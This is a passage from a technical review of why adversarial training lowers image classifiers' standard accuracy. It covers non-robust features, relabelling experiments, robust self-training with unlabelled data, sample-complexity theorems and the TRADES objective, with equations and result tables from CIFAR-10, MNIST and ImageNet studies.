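Crawford and colleagues think the network had gone back to relying on fragile patterns. When they used it to build another set of images by the same procedure, the new images looked like those built from an ordinary network. They suggest that robust features are partly made up of non-robust ones, so a network can still pick out the fragile parts from the edited images. This agrees with *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), which describes small predictive patterns that look meaningless alone but are entangled with patterns people recognise. The two kinds of feature may therefore be harder to separate in photographs than the strong and weak features were in the artificial task.

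### Labels that look wrong

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether fragile patterns help with ordinary classification by building a training set from which a network could learn the right classes only through those patterns.

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. Give each training image a new class, either at random or by a fixed rule that moves each class to the next one on the list, so that deer become dogs.
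3. Alter the image with 100 steps of PGD, within a distance of 0.5, so that the ordinary network assigns it to the new class. To a person it still looks like a deer.
4. Label the altered image "dog".
5. Train a fresh network on these images in the ordinary way, and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

They did the same with Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in nine broad groups such as dogs, fish and insects.

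| Training labels | Standard accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Standard accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| New class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| New class is the next on the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 images that had been altered to fool another network, each labelled as the class it was altered to resemble, such as a deer labelled "dog". The new network recognised many real dogs, and its accuracy on unaltered images was above the 10% expected from guessing. They concluded that the alterations contain patterns that real images of the new class also have.

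Gabriel Goh objected in a published comment that the random-label set might leak robust features. Suppose such a feature equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attacker can shift it by 0.1. Random relabelling makes the feature useless on average, but the attack then pushes every image slightly towards its new label, and a network could learn from that small push. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accepted the point in *Discussion and Author Responses* and said it was one of their main reasons for building the next-class set. In that set, a robust feature still indicates the old class, because the attack is too weak to reverse it. A network that relied on visible shapes would therefore label the deer in the test set as dogs and get almost nothing right. This makes the 43.7% accuracy from training on the next-class set better evidence than the 63.3% from the random-label set.

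Another commenter, Eric Wallace, suggested that the new network was merely copying what the old one had learned. Engstrom and colleagues replied that the experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures, so the new network can't be copying the old one's weights. It may well be copying features, but this would raise accuracy on real images only if those features were useful for classifying them.

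They also said their networks relied more on the fragile patterns than on the visible shapes, but that depends on the attack. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) ran the next-class experiment with PGD and scored the new network against both the correct labels and the shifted ones. With the straight-line limit, the network matched the correct labels 33.2% of the time and the shifted ones 27.3%. With the usual limit on each colour value, the figures were 23.7% and 40.4%, so the visible shapes had more influence under that limit.

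### Useful patterns and plain mistakes

Nakkiran's main objection was that some adversarial examples exploit no useful pattern. To defend against an attack that reverses a useful pattern, the developer has to make the network rely on that pattern less, which may reduce accuracy. If the attack instead exploits a quirk of one network's weights, the developer may be able to remove the quirk without reducing accuracy.

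To find attacks of the latter sort, Nakkiran trained ten extra networks f₁, …, f₁₀ from different random starting weights. His attack on a network f minimises

$$L(f,x',t)+\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L(f_i,x',y),$$

which favours an altered image x′ that f assigns to the wrong class t while the other ten still give the right class y. At ε = 8/255, this fooled f 98.6% of the time but fooled a newly trained network in the same way only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for PGD. When he ran the next-class experiment on these images, the new network had 2.5% accuracy on the correct labels. It had learned only the visible shapes.

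He also built a task with no fragile patterns in it. The images are all black or all white, with a little noise in the pixels, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. But a ResNet trained until it had memorised nearly all of 10,000 examples, including the wrong labels, changed its answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. Stopping training after one pass through the data gave a robust network. On this task a network can be robust without losing accuracy, because the fragility came from overfitting.

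Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had claimed that fixing such mistakes will not get rid of adversarial examples as long as networks also use fragile patterns. They said they had never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features.

Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how often an ordinary attack relies on each weakness. They trained four more networks by the same recipe as the attacked one and compared the four networks' average output before and after the attack altered the image. If that output hardly changed, the attack had probably exploited a quirk of the attacked network. By their loosest threshold, about 64% of successful PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 were of this sort at ε = 1/255, but only 0.2% were at 8/255. So at 8/255, the size of change used in most of the research, PGD almost always alters patterns that other networks also use. Nakkiran's attack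 shows that quirks still exist at that size, but PGD seldom exploits them.

Crawford and colleagues then tested sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that applies worst-case changes to the network's weights instead of its input. At ε = 1/255 it raised robust accuracy from 66.5% to 79.1% and more than halved the share of attacks that exploited quirks. But the average change needed to alter the shared patterns stayed at 0.013, or about 3 steps out of 255, while adversarial training raised it to 0.051, or about 13 steps. Earlier work had found that sharpness-aware minimisation gives some robustness without lowering standard accuracy. These findings are what one would expect if adversarial training lowers standard accuracy by changing which patterns a network uses and not by removing quirks, although the two training methods differ in other ways too.

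Even so, a useful fragile pattern may add nothing that a network couldn't get from robust ones. Ilyas and colleagues describe an artificial task in which ordinary training finds an accurate but fragile classifier, while adversarial training finds one that is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Fragile patterns alone were enough for 43.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but this doesn't show how far the ordinary network's 95.3% accuracy would fall without them.

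### Adding pixels one group at a time

Tsipras and colleagues came closer to measuring this with a much simpler model, a linear classifier trained on the fives and sevens from MNIST. It multiplies each of the 784 pixels by a weight and adds up the results, so each pixel is a feature. A pixel's average agreement with the label shows how useful it is.

As in the bell-curve example, every weight increases how far an attacker can shift the classifier's score, so a pixel is worth using, roughly, only if its agreement with the label is at least ε. With ε = 0.2, the ordinary classifier's absolute weights added up to 41.08, so an attacker could shift its score by 0.2 × 41.08, or 8.2. After adversarial training, the sum was 13.69 and the possible shift was 2.7. The ordinary classifier gave weight to pixels with almost no relation to the label, while the robust one used no pixel whose agreement with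 the label was below a certain threshold.

Tsipras and colleagues then ranked the pixels from most to least predictive and trained classifiers without adversarial examples on only the top-ranked ones. Beyond a certain point, each added group of weakly predictive pixels raised standard accuracy and lowered robust accuracy, so the trade-off from the artificial task also appeared in real images. A classifier restricted to a few strongly predictive pixels was more robust than the adversarially trained one.

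Some of the robust classifier's apparent loss of accuracy may be an error in the published figures. Its standard accuracy on the test set is listed as 70.05% and its accuracy under attack as 74.65%, which is impossible by definition. The ranking experiment doesn't depend on that comparison, but it does assume that single pixels are meaningful features. This assumption is reasonable for centred handwritten digits but poor for photographs, where a deer may stand anywhere in the frame.

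### Edges and shapes

For deep networks, the evidence is more visual. The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels shows which small changes to an image would most affect the network's answer. Tsipras and colleagues plotted these gradients as pictures, after only rescaling them and clipping extreme values. The gradients look like noise for ordinary networks, but for adversarially trained networks they follow the edges of the object and other parts of the image that a person would pick out.

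The same difference appears when the attacker can change images far more than in training. On Restricted ImageNet, robust networks were trained against changes of up to 1 in straight-line distance, and PGD was then run with a limit of 40. The altered images that fooled an ordinary network looked like noisy copies of the originals, while those that fooled a robust network often looked like members of another class. Blending an original image with one of the latter gave a smooth and fairly believable change from one class to another, which until then had usually required a network built to generate images.

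Their explanation is that people also ignore small changes to pixel values, so training a network to ignore them pushes it towards patterns that people use. The pictures are persuasive, but Tsipras and colleagues called this work exploratory, and they did not measure how well people could recognise the altered images. Edges in a gradient also don't prove that a network recognises objects as people do.

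If the explanation is right, robust networks are easier to inspect. Some tools produce clean images of what an ordinary network responds to, but Ilyas and colleagues warn that these tools may hide fragile patterns the network uses. With a robust network, developers have less need to clean up the images.

### Gains on other tasks

Robust networks are also useful for tasks they weren't trained to do, such as style transfer. This technique repaints a photograph in the style of a chosen painting by matching activations in a classifier's layers. Style transfer had worked well with VGG, an older network, but failed with ordinary ResNets. Reiichiro Nakano found that it works with an adversarially trained ResNet.

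To find the reason, Engstrom and colleagues measured how far an attacker could move a layer's activations, relative to the usual distance between the activations of two different images. By this measure, the first few layers of VGG were almost as robust as those of the robust ResNet, but VGG's later layers were less robust. Style transfer failed when it used only one of those later layers, but it still worked with the last layer of the robust ResNet.

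Transfer learning is a more common use. A developer adapts a network trained on a large collection such as ImageNet to a new task with fewer images. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found that adversarially trained networks often did better on the new tasks than ordinary ones, despite their lower accuracy on ImageNet itself.

Training on altered images can even raise standard accuracy, but simply mixing them with unaltered ones is not enough. When Tsipras and colleagues trained on equal parts of both at ε = 8/255, standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 84.72%, compared with 79.57% from altered images alone and 92.20% from ordinary training. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, thought that mixing the two kinds of image caused part of the loss. Many image networks contain normalisation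 layers, which rescale activations using their mean and spread, and these differ between altered and unaltered images. Their method, AdvProp, keeps separate statistics for each kind during training and uses only those for unaltered images at test time. It raised standard accuracy on ImageNet above that of ordinary training. AdvProp was designed for accuracy, not resistance to attack, so it doesn't remove the trade-off, but it shows that training on altered images need not make a network worse on ordinary ones.

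### Robustness during fine-tuning

Developers now often start from a network someone else trained, and adapting it to a new task can change its robustness as well as its accuracy. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025), Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues tracked both while adapting an ordinary vision transformer trained on 14 million images. They compared seven fine-tuning methods, some of which update every weight and others only a small fraction, and initially tested the network every 50 steps. Their PGD attack was limited to ε = 1/255, an eighth of the usual size.

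On Caltech256, a set of photographs in 256 classes, several of the methods reached about 90% standard accuracy within 1,000 steps. Robust accuracy also rose at first, to about 25% near step 400, but then fell to about 10% by the end of training. Li and colleagues think the network first adapts the general patterns it already has and later learns fragile ones to gain the last few points of accuracy. The timing fits this account, although they did not identify the patterns.

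The size of the conflict depended on the task. On CIFAR-10, whose ten classes overlap with the original training data, robust accuracy stayed fairly stable while standard accuracy rose its last two points. On sets of bird species and dog breeds, where the differences between classes are finer, robust accuracy fell sharply over the last ten points of standard accuracy gained. On all five datasets, updating every weight during fine-tuning gave a worse balance between the two accuracies than the best of the more limited methods.

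Li and colleagues also tested whether networks fine-tuned on one kind of picture, such as clip art, could recognise the same objects in other kinds, such as sketches or photographs. This ability rose with standard accuracy and then levelled off, with no fall like the one in adversarial robustness. A network can therefore become easier to attack while still coping with unfamiliar kinds of pictures, and a developer who tests only one of these properties could easily be wrong about the other.

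Standard accuracy is also a narrow measure. The test images normally come from the same collection as the training images, where fragile patterns are as useful as any others. A developer who only needs to sort such images and expects no attacker is worse off with a robust network that makes eight more errors per hundred. But a developer who wants to reuse the network's layers for another task, or to see which parts of an image affected its answer, may prefer the robust network despite those errors.

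## How too little training data produces the loss

The network that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 classifies every training image correctly, even under attack, and makes errors only on images it hasn't seen. In *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019) concluded from this that the network is large enough for its task.

That may mean 50,000 images are too few, but it doesn't prove it, because a large network can memorise its training images even if the data contain an inherent conflict. The theory shows that a shortage of examples can lower both accuracies on tasks where an accurate and robust classifier exists.

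### Why robust accuracy needs more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied two equally common classes that scatter around opposite centres:

$$x\sim\mathcal N(y\,\theta^{*},\,\sigma^{2}I),\qquad \lVert\theta^{*}\rVert_2=\sqrt d .$$

The learner has to estimate θ* from examples. Suppose there are d = 10,000 features, every entry of θ* is +1 or −1, and the noise σ is 5.

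One example is enough for high standard accuracy. The learner multiplies the example by its label and uses the result as the classifier's weights. To classify a new example, it multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the products to get a score. The true parts of the two examples agree in every feature and contribute 10,000 to the score. The noise mostly cancels, leaving a random error with a standard deviation of about 2,550. The score has the wrong sign only if this error is nearly four standard deviations in the wrong direction, so standard accuracy is above 99.9%.

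An attacker who can shift every feature by ε lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and the noise in the weights doesn't cancel in that sum. Each weight is ±1 plus noise of size 5, so the absolute weights average about 4.07 and add up to about 40,700. With ε = 0.5, the attacker can lower the score by about 20,300, twice what the true pattern contributes, so robust accuracy is practically zero. A classifier with weights equal to θ* would be robust, because the attacker could lower its score by only 5,000, and the remaining 5,000 would be ten times the noise in the score.

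Averaging n labelled examples reduces the noise in each weight to 5/√n. Robust accuracy is then about 30% with four examples and above 99% with ten. With 100 million features and σ = 50, one example still gives high standard accuracy, but reaching 50% robust accuracy takes about 480 examples, compared with about five before. The number of examples needed grows by a factor of about 100, the square root of the 10,000-fold increase in features.

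Schmidt and colleagues proved that no other algorithm does much better. Suppose each entry of θ* is itself a random draw from a bell curve with standard deviation 1. After n examples, the best estimate of θ* is a vector z whose entries have a typical size of √(n/(σ²+n)). Given the data, the next example of class +1 follows a bell curve centred on z, and the next example of class −1 follows an identical curve centred on −z. An attacker who moves both centres to zero makes the classes indistinguishable, and any classifier can only guess. The rules permit this if no entry of z is larger than ε. The largest of d entries is about √(2 ln d) times the typical one, so the attack works as long as

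$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{\sigma^{2}+n}}\;\sqrt{2\ln d}\;\le\;\varepsilon .$$

With σ proportional to d^{1/4}, this holds until n reaches a constant times ε²√d / ln d. Averaging succeeds with about ε²√d examples when ε is a small constant, so the two bounds differ by a factor of about ln d.

How much extra data robustness requires depends heavily on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues also analysed a task in which every feature is exactly +1 or −1. Rounding each feature to the nearer of these values undoes any shift smaller than 1, so a classifier that rounds first needs no more examples for robustness than for standard accuracy. MNIST's pixels are nearly all black or white, and building a similar thresholding step into the network greatly reduced the number of MNIST images needed for robust accuracy, but it made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. MNIST's nearly binary pixels may be one reason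 adversarial training lowered the standard accuracy of Mądry's network by only 0.4 points on that dataset.

They also trained networks on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Reaching any given accuracy under attack took many more training images than reaching the same accuracy without an attack. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, standard accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did.

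All of this helps to explain why robust accuracy is low, but not why an adversarially trained network is less accurate on unaltered images than an ordinary network trained on the same 50,000 images.

### A staircase and a straight line

Raghunathan and colleagues built a small task to show how this can happen. Each input is a number, usually whole but occasionally off by a little, say 0.1. The correct output is the nearest whole number, so 3.9, 4 and 4.1 should all give 4, and a graph of the correct outputs looks like a staircase. The attacker may move an input by 0.1 within its step, which never changes the correct output. A learner that finds the staircase is therefore both accurate and robust.

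The learner fits a smooth curve, with a penalty for bending it. Suppose it has training examples only at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Ordinary training finds a straight line through them. The line is wrong by 0.1 at the rare inputs that are slightly off a whole number, but it is exactly right at whole numbers the learner has never seen, such as 7, where it predicts 7.

Adversarial training also requires the curve to be level around each training example. This is correct, since the steps really are level. But a curve that is level near 4 and bends as little as possible stays almost level after that, so at 7 it predicts a little over 4. The curve has the right shape near the training examples but loses the overall trend that made the straight line accurate elsewhere.

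In the simulations, most of the data fell on the first five steps. With 40 examples, the robust curve had a higher standard error than the line. With 25,000 examples, which covered every step, the robust curve had the lower standard error. Poor optimisation can't be the cause, because the fitting problem is convex and can be solved exactly. Adding randomly altered examples instead of the worst ones produced the same pattern.

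The loss in accuracy disappears if the robust answer is simple. When Raghunathan and colleagues gave every step the same height, the correct graph became a flat line, and adversarial training lowered the standard error because requiring a level curve helped average out noise in the outputs.

### Correct examples that make a linear fit worse

The same thing happens in linear regression. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) derived exactly when extra examples do harm. In their setting, each output is a weighted sum of the inputs, without noise. There are fewer examples than weights, so many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly, and the learner picks the set with the smallest sum of squares.

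Suppose there are three weights, and the true values of the first two are 1 and 0. The only training input is (0, 0, 1), which determines only the third weight, so the learner sets the first two to 0. Suppose also that the square of the first feature averages 1 and the square of the second averages 9. The standard error is then 1 × 1² + 9 × 0² = 1.

Adding the input (1, 1, 0), with its correct output of 1, forces the first two weights to add up to 1. The smallest such weights are ½ and ½, which raise the standard error to 1 × ¼ + 9 × ¼ = 2.5. The first weight has improved, but the second has got worse, and an error in the second weight counts nine times as much as an equal error in the first.

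In general, the change in standard error is

$$L_{\text{std}}(\hat\theta_{\text{std}})-L_{\text{std}}(\hat\theta_{\text{aug}})=v^{\top}\Sigma v+2\,w^{\top}\Sigma v ,$$

where θ̂_std is the fit without the extra examples and θ̂_aug the fit with them. The matrix Σ records how much the inputs vary in each direction. The vector v is the part of the true weights that the extra examples newly determine, and w is the part that remains undetermined. The v term is a benefit and is never negative. The term that mixes v and w can be negative, and if it outweighs the benefit, the extra examples do harm. In the example, the two terms are 2.5 and −4, for a total of −1.5.

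If the original examples cover every direction, w is zero and the extra examples can't raise the standard error. So the extra examples, though all correct, can do harm only when the original ones leave some direction uncovered.

### Borrowing the standard model's answers

A learner on the staircase could avoid the loss if it had examples on the missing steps. Nobody would need to label them, because the straight line already gives the right outputs there. Robust self-training uses this idea. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) and *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues, 2019) were among the papers that introduced the method.

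1. Train a standard model on the labelled examples.
2. Use it to label a large number of unlabelled inputs.
3. Train a new model adversarially on both sets.

For noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled inputs, Raghunathan and colleagues proved in 2020 that a version of this method removes the trade-off. Consider all the weight vectors that fit the labelled examples and give each input the same output before and after any permitted change. The true weights θ* are among them, provided the changes never alter the correct output. Robust self-training selects the vector θ_rst whose predictions on the unlabelled inputs are closest to those of the standard model θ_std. It measures closeness by

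$$(\theta-\theta_{\text{std}})^{\top}\Sigma\,(\theta-\theta_{\text{std}}),$$

which is also how standard error measures the distance from θ*. The permitted vectors form a line, a plane or a flat set of higher dimension, so θ_rst is the foot of the perpendicular from θ_std to that set. By Pythagoras's theorem, with distances measured through Σ,

$$\lVert\theta_{\text{std}}-\theta^{*}\rVert_{\Sigma}^{2}=\lVert\theta_{\text{std}}-\theta_{\text{rst}}\rVert_{\Sigma}^{2}+\lVert\theta_{\text{rst}}-\theta^{*}\rVert_{\Sigma}^{2}.$$

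The left side is the standard model's error and the last term is the new model's error, so the new model's error can't be larger than the standard model's. The new model's robust error equals its standard error because its outputs don't change under attack.

In the three-weight example, the first two weights still have to add up to 1. When the second weight counts nine times as much as the first, the closest such pair to (0, 0) is (0.9, 0.1). This pair has a standard error of 0.1, compared with 1 for the standard fit and 2.5 for the fit that simply added the extra example.

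### Half a million unlabelled photographs

The theorem doesn't cover neural networks or noisy labels, so whether robust self-training helps on photographs has to be tested experimentally. CIFAR-10 is a hand-labelled part of a much larger collection, 80 Million Tiny Images, and Carmon and colleagues took more pictures from it. Most pictures in the larger collection belong to none of CIFAR-10's ten classes, so the researchers trained a classifier with an eleventh class for everything else and used its scores to select 50,000 pictures for each of the ten.

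Their networks reached 89.7% standard accuracy and 62.5% robust accuracy with TRADES, which gives unaltered images their own loss term. In 2020, Raghunathan and colleagues used the same extra images with both TRADES and ordinary adversarial training. The attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 and used 20 steps of PGD.

| Training method | Unlabelled images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
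|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | none | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | none | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary self-training | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training, adversarial | 500,000 | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Robust self-training, TRADES | 500,000 | 89.7% | 63.1% |

With the extra images, adversarial training's standard accuracy rose 4.5 points from 87.3%, and its robust accuracy rose 12.7 points from 45.8%. Both could hardly have risen so much if the original accuracies had been the highest the data allow, so at least part of the original loss was avoidable.

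A loss remained, however. The 91.8% network should be compared with the ordinary network that used the same extra images, which reached 96.4%. The gap is 4.6 points, down from 7.9 without the extra images. In 2019, Raghunathan and colleagues had written that unlabelled data, possibly in large amounts, would be all that was needed to mitigate the trade-off. For CIFAR-10, half a million images closed a little under half of the gap.

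Both the extra images and their borrowed labels seem to matter. Another method, robust consistency training, uses the unlabelled images only to teach the network not to change its answer under attack. It reached 83.2% standard accuracy, slightly less than TRADES reached without any extra images. This agrees with the linear theory, in which the borrowed labels help by keeping the robust model close to the standard one.

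Raghunathan and colleagues also varied the number of labelled images. In the 2019 experiments, they trained on between a fortieth and all of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, with attackers limited to changes of 1 to 4 per colour value. The gap in standard accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training shrank as the training set grew. They expected more data to close it, but they were extrapolating from attacks at most half the usual size. In the 2020 experiments, robust self-training improved on adversarial training at every sample size, and the improvement was about three times as large with little data as with a lot. When the attacker's changes were small enough, robust self-training also had higher standard accuracy than ordinary training.

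Adversarial training against some attacks causes no loss in standard accuracy. When the attacker could rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by about a tenth of its width, adversarial training raised standard accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%, and robust self-training raised it to 95.8%. Classifiers benefit from ignoring slight rotations anyway, as in the version of the staircase with level steps.

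### Robust overfitting

Networks trained in the ordinary way usually improve or hold steady on test images when training continues long after they have fitted the training set. Rice and colleagues (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that in adversarial training, the loss under attack eventually starts rising on the test images while it keeps falling on the training images. This is called robust overfitting, and its onset seems closely tied to when the developer lowers the learning rate.

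The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means keeping an earlier version of the network. On CIFAR-10, with an attacker who could move each image a straight-line distance of at most 128/255, this lowered the robust test error from 31.1% to 28.4%. With early stopping, the original PGD training did as well as the best newer methods of the time. Some of the apparent progress of those methods may therefore have come from when their developers stopped training.

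More data greatly reduces robust overfitting. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on CIFAR-10 for 400 passes through the data. Without extra images, the best version appeared before the 90th pass, but with 20 million synthetic images it appeared at the end. One would expect this if the network originally had too few images to learn a general rule and so memorised how to resist attacks on particular ones. Robust overfitting concerns robust accuracy, though, so early stopping doesn't by itself recover the lost standard accuracy.

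### When more data helps and when it hurts

Tsipras and colleagues seem to have found that adversarial training raised standard accuracy when there were few training images, especially on MNIST, and lowered it when there were many. If the loss came from too little data, it should instead shrink as the training set grows.

Tsipras et al. and Raghunathan et al. both found that adversarial training helps on MNIST when images are scarce, but they disagree about the full dataset. With all the images and an attacker who could shift each pixel by up to 0.3, Tsipras et al. measured a fall in standard accuracy from 99.31% to 97.37%. Raghunathan et al. saw no fall when they used different starting weights, which made adversarial training converge faster. They think the network Tsipras et al. trained had not finished learning. If so, the MNIST loss was a failure of optimisation and is weak evidence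 about the effect of dataset size.

On CIFAR-10, the two groups mostly studied different training set sizes. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap shrank between 1,250 and 50,000 images. With only about 100 images, they too found that adversarial training could be slightly better than ordinary training. Overall, adversarial training seems to produce a small gain with very few images, then a loss that shrinks as more are added.

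Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, proved that more data can help, hurt, or do both in turn, depending on the strength of the attacker. One of their examples has a single feature that averages +1 for one class and −1 for the other, with noise of size 2. The learner only has to find out whether the feature's weight should be positive or negative. It multiplies each training example by its label and takes the average, u. Ordinary training gives the weight the sign of u. Adversarial training first moves u towards zero by ε, and past zero if u is smaller than ε:

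$$w=W\,\mathrm{sign}\big(u-\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(u)\big),$$

where W is the largest weight allowed. If the average in the training set is 0.7 and ε is 0.9, the weight comes out negative and the classifier has the classes backwards. The table gives the chance that the sign is right, calculated from this formula.

| Training examples | No attacker | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.9 | ε = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
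| 1 | 69% | 68% | 66% | 63% |
| 2 | 76% | 73% | 68% | 62% |
| 20 | 99% | 88% | 60% | 34% |
| 100 | 100% | 99% | 69% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 94% | under 1% |

At ε = 0.5, the robust learner improves steadily as the training set grows, but its gap with the ordinary learner widens from 1 point to 11 before shrinking to zero. Whether more data appears to widen or close the gap therefore depends on the training set sizes studied.

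At ε = 0.9, more data hurts at first and then helps. With two examples, u varies so widely that it often exceeds ε. With 20, u is almost always positive, but about 40% of the time it is below 0.9 and the attack reverses its sign. With 1,000, u is almost always close enough to 1 that the attack doesn't reverse its sign. As ε approaches 1, the range of training set sizes over which more data hurts grows without limit. At ε = 1.2, the attacker can move the average example past the midpoint between the classes, so more data makes the learner more consistently wrong.

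CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 4 per colour value resembles the ε = 0.5 column. The weak features in Tsipras's artificial task correspond to ε = 1.2, because the attacker can shift each one by twice its average. In Min and colleagues' formula, each feature contributes to the loss separately, so if some useful patterns in photographs are stronger than the attacker's changes and others are weaker, more data would remove only part of the accuracy loss.

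The exact thresholds apply only to this simple learner. When Min and colleagues trained support vector machines on two such features with noise of size 1, more data was already harmful at ε = 0.7. More data may therefore harm more complicated models even when the attacker is weaker, although none of these simulations used photographs.

### How much data robustness could need

In the task that Schmidt and colleagues analysed, the number of examples needed for robustness grows with the square root of the number of features. Other tasks are far worse. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, proved what they call the No Free Robustness theorem. For any size of training set, there is a family of two-class tasks with three properties:

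- Every task has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy.
- A simple learning algorithm always finds a classifier with 100% standard accuracy.
- Averaged over the family, every learning algorithm has less than 51% robust accuracy.

In the proof, the label depends on a lookup table filled in at random. For 50,000 training examples, each input has 22 features that are randomly +1 or −1, and their combination picks the table entry. One more feature equals the label times a tiny number δ. A model trained the ordinary way can predict the label from that feature, but an attacker can set the feature to zero by changing it by δ.

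A robust learner therefore has to know the table, which has 2²² (about 4.2 million) entries. The training set covers at most 50,000 of them, or 1.2%. The rest are independent coin flips, so the learner guesses those correctly half the time, and its overall robust accuracy can't exceed about 50.6%. Someone who knew the table could round the 22 features and classify every input correctly under attack. Each additional feature doubles the size of the table and so roughly doubles the data needed.

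Bubeck and colleagues' task also has a small extra feature that gives the label away, but the obstacle there is computation, while here it is missing information. Prach and Lampert also proved that if inputs are bounded and a robust classifier exists, exponentially many examples are always enough for a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example to succeed.

The theorem takes its labels from a random table, unlike real photographs, so it shows only how bad the shortage can be. To test whether CIFAR-10 is similar, Prach and Lampert split its images into 3,072 principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. They trained both ordinary networks and networks with a guaranteed level of robustness on the same selections of components. The guarantee covers any change of up to 36/255 in straight-line distance.

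| Components kept | Share of variance | Standard accuracy, ordinary network | Guaranteed robust accuracy, robust network |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,072 | 100% | 94% | 62% |
| The first 16 | 72% | 43% | 31% |
| All but the first 512 | 2% | 85% | 9% |
| The first 16 and all after the 512th | 74% | 86% | 35% |

The faint components, which hold 2% of the variance, are enough for 85% standard accuracy but are almost useless to a robust network. The 16 strongest components are large enough to withstand the attack, and networks using them could fit the training images almost perfectly but did poorly on new images. In this respect CIFAR-10 resembles the lookup table, though only partly, because the robust network with all the components did much better than chance.

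Prach and Lampert then trained robust networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, keeping total computation the same. Each doubling of the training set added about five points of guaranteed robust accuracy. More computation without more data helped much less. Capacity wasn't the limit at this size, since their robust networks could fit the training images almost perfectly. The special architecture wasn't the limit either, since by changing only the loss function, they trained one design to either 93.2% standard accuracy with no guaranteed robustness, or 76.8% standard accuracy with 61.7% guaranteed robust accuracy.

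They also estimated that the nearest-example classifier would need at least 10³¹ images for the distance from a typical test image to its closest training image to fall to about 1. They based this on how distances between CIFAR-10 images shrink as the dataset grows, from which they inferred that the images vary in about 28 independent ways. The number is a poor forecast for neural networks, which don't need a close match for every test image. Five points per doubling is a much more encouraging rate, but the gains shrank when Prach and Lampert added up to a million synthetic images without also enlarging the network.

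## How the training objective sets the exchange rate

Developers can also reduce the loss of accuracy by changing the training objective, without collecting more images. With TRADES, a method Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2019, they can choose how much standard accuracy to give up for robustness.

### Two ways to fail under attack

A classifier fails on an attacked image for one of two reasons. Either it was already wrong about the unaltered image, or it was right but a permitted change is enough to alter its answer. Images of the second kind lie within ε of the decision boundary, where the classifier switches from one answer to another. Zhang and colleagues call their share the boundary error. No image belongs to both groups, so

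$$\mathcal R_{\text{rob}}(f)=\mathcal R_{\text{std}}(f)+\mathcal R_{\text{bdy}}(f).$$

Mądry's CIFAR-10 network has 87.3% standard accuracy and 47.0% robust accuracy. Its robust error of 53.0% is the sum of a 12.7% standard error and a 40.3% boundary error. In the task with alternating stripes, the classifier that follows the stripes has only boundary error, and the one that always gives the same answer has only standard error.

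Gradient-based training can't minimise these errors directly, because they are counts of mistakes, and a tiny change in the weights usually leaves a count unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced each count with a smooth loss. For two classes, let y be +1 or −1 and let the sign of the score f(x) be the classifier's answer. The objective is then

$$\min_f\;\mathbb E\Big[\,\phi\big(y\,f(x)\big)+\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\phi\big(f(x)\,f(x+\delta)/\lambda\big)\Big],$$

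where φ is a decreasing function, such as log₂(1 + e⁻ᵗ), whose value is at least 1 whenever t is zero or negative. If an image lies within ε of the boundary, some permitted change reverses the sign of its score or brings it to zero. The product f(x)f(x+δ) is then zero or negative, and the image adds at least 1 to the second term. The average of that term can therefore never be smaller than the boundary error.

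Zhang and colleagues proved that no bound of this kind could be tighter than theirs and still hold for every data distribution, but the bound may be fairly loose on a particular dataset. They tested it on distinguishing ones from threes in MNIST and described the gap between the bound and the true value as very small, at 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points. But the robust error in that test was only about 0.6%, so the bound was roughly twice the quantity it was meant to approximate.

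### The training method

With more than two classes, TRADES uses cross-entropy for L and moves the weight outside the second term. Writing β for 1/λ, the loss is

$$\mathbb E\Big[\,L\big(f(x),y\big)+\beta\,\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L\big(f(x),f(x+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

The first term of the training objective measures accuracy on the unaltered image. The second measures how far an attacker can shift the network's output by altering that image.

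1. Add a very small amount of random noise to each image. Without it, the two outputs are identical, the gradient of their difference is zero, and the attack can't get started.
2. Take ten steps of PGD, each in the direction that increases the difference between the two outputs.
3. Update the weights to reduce the sum of the two terms.

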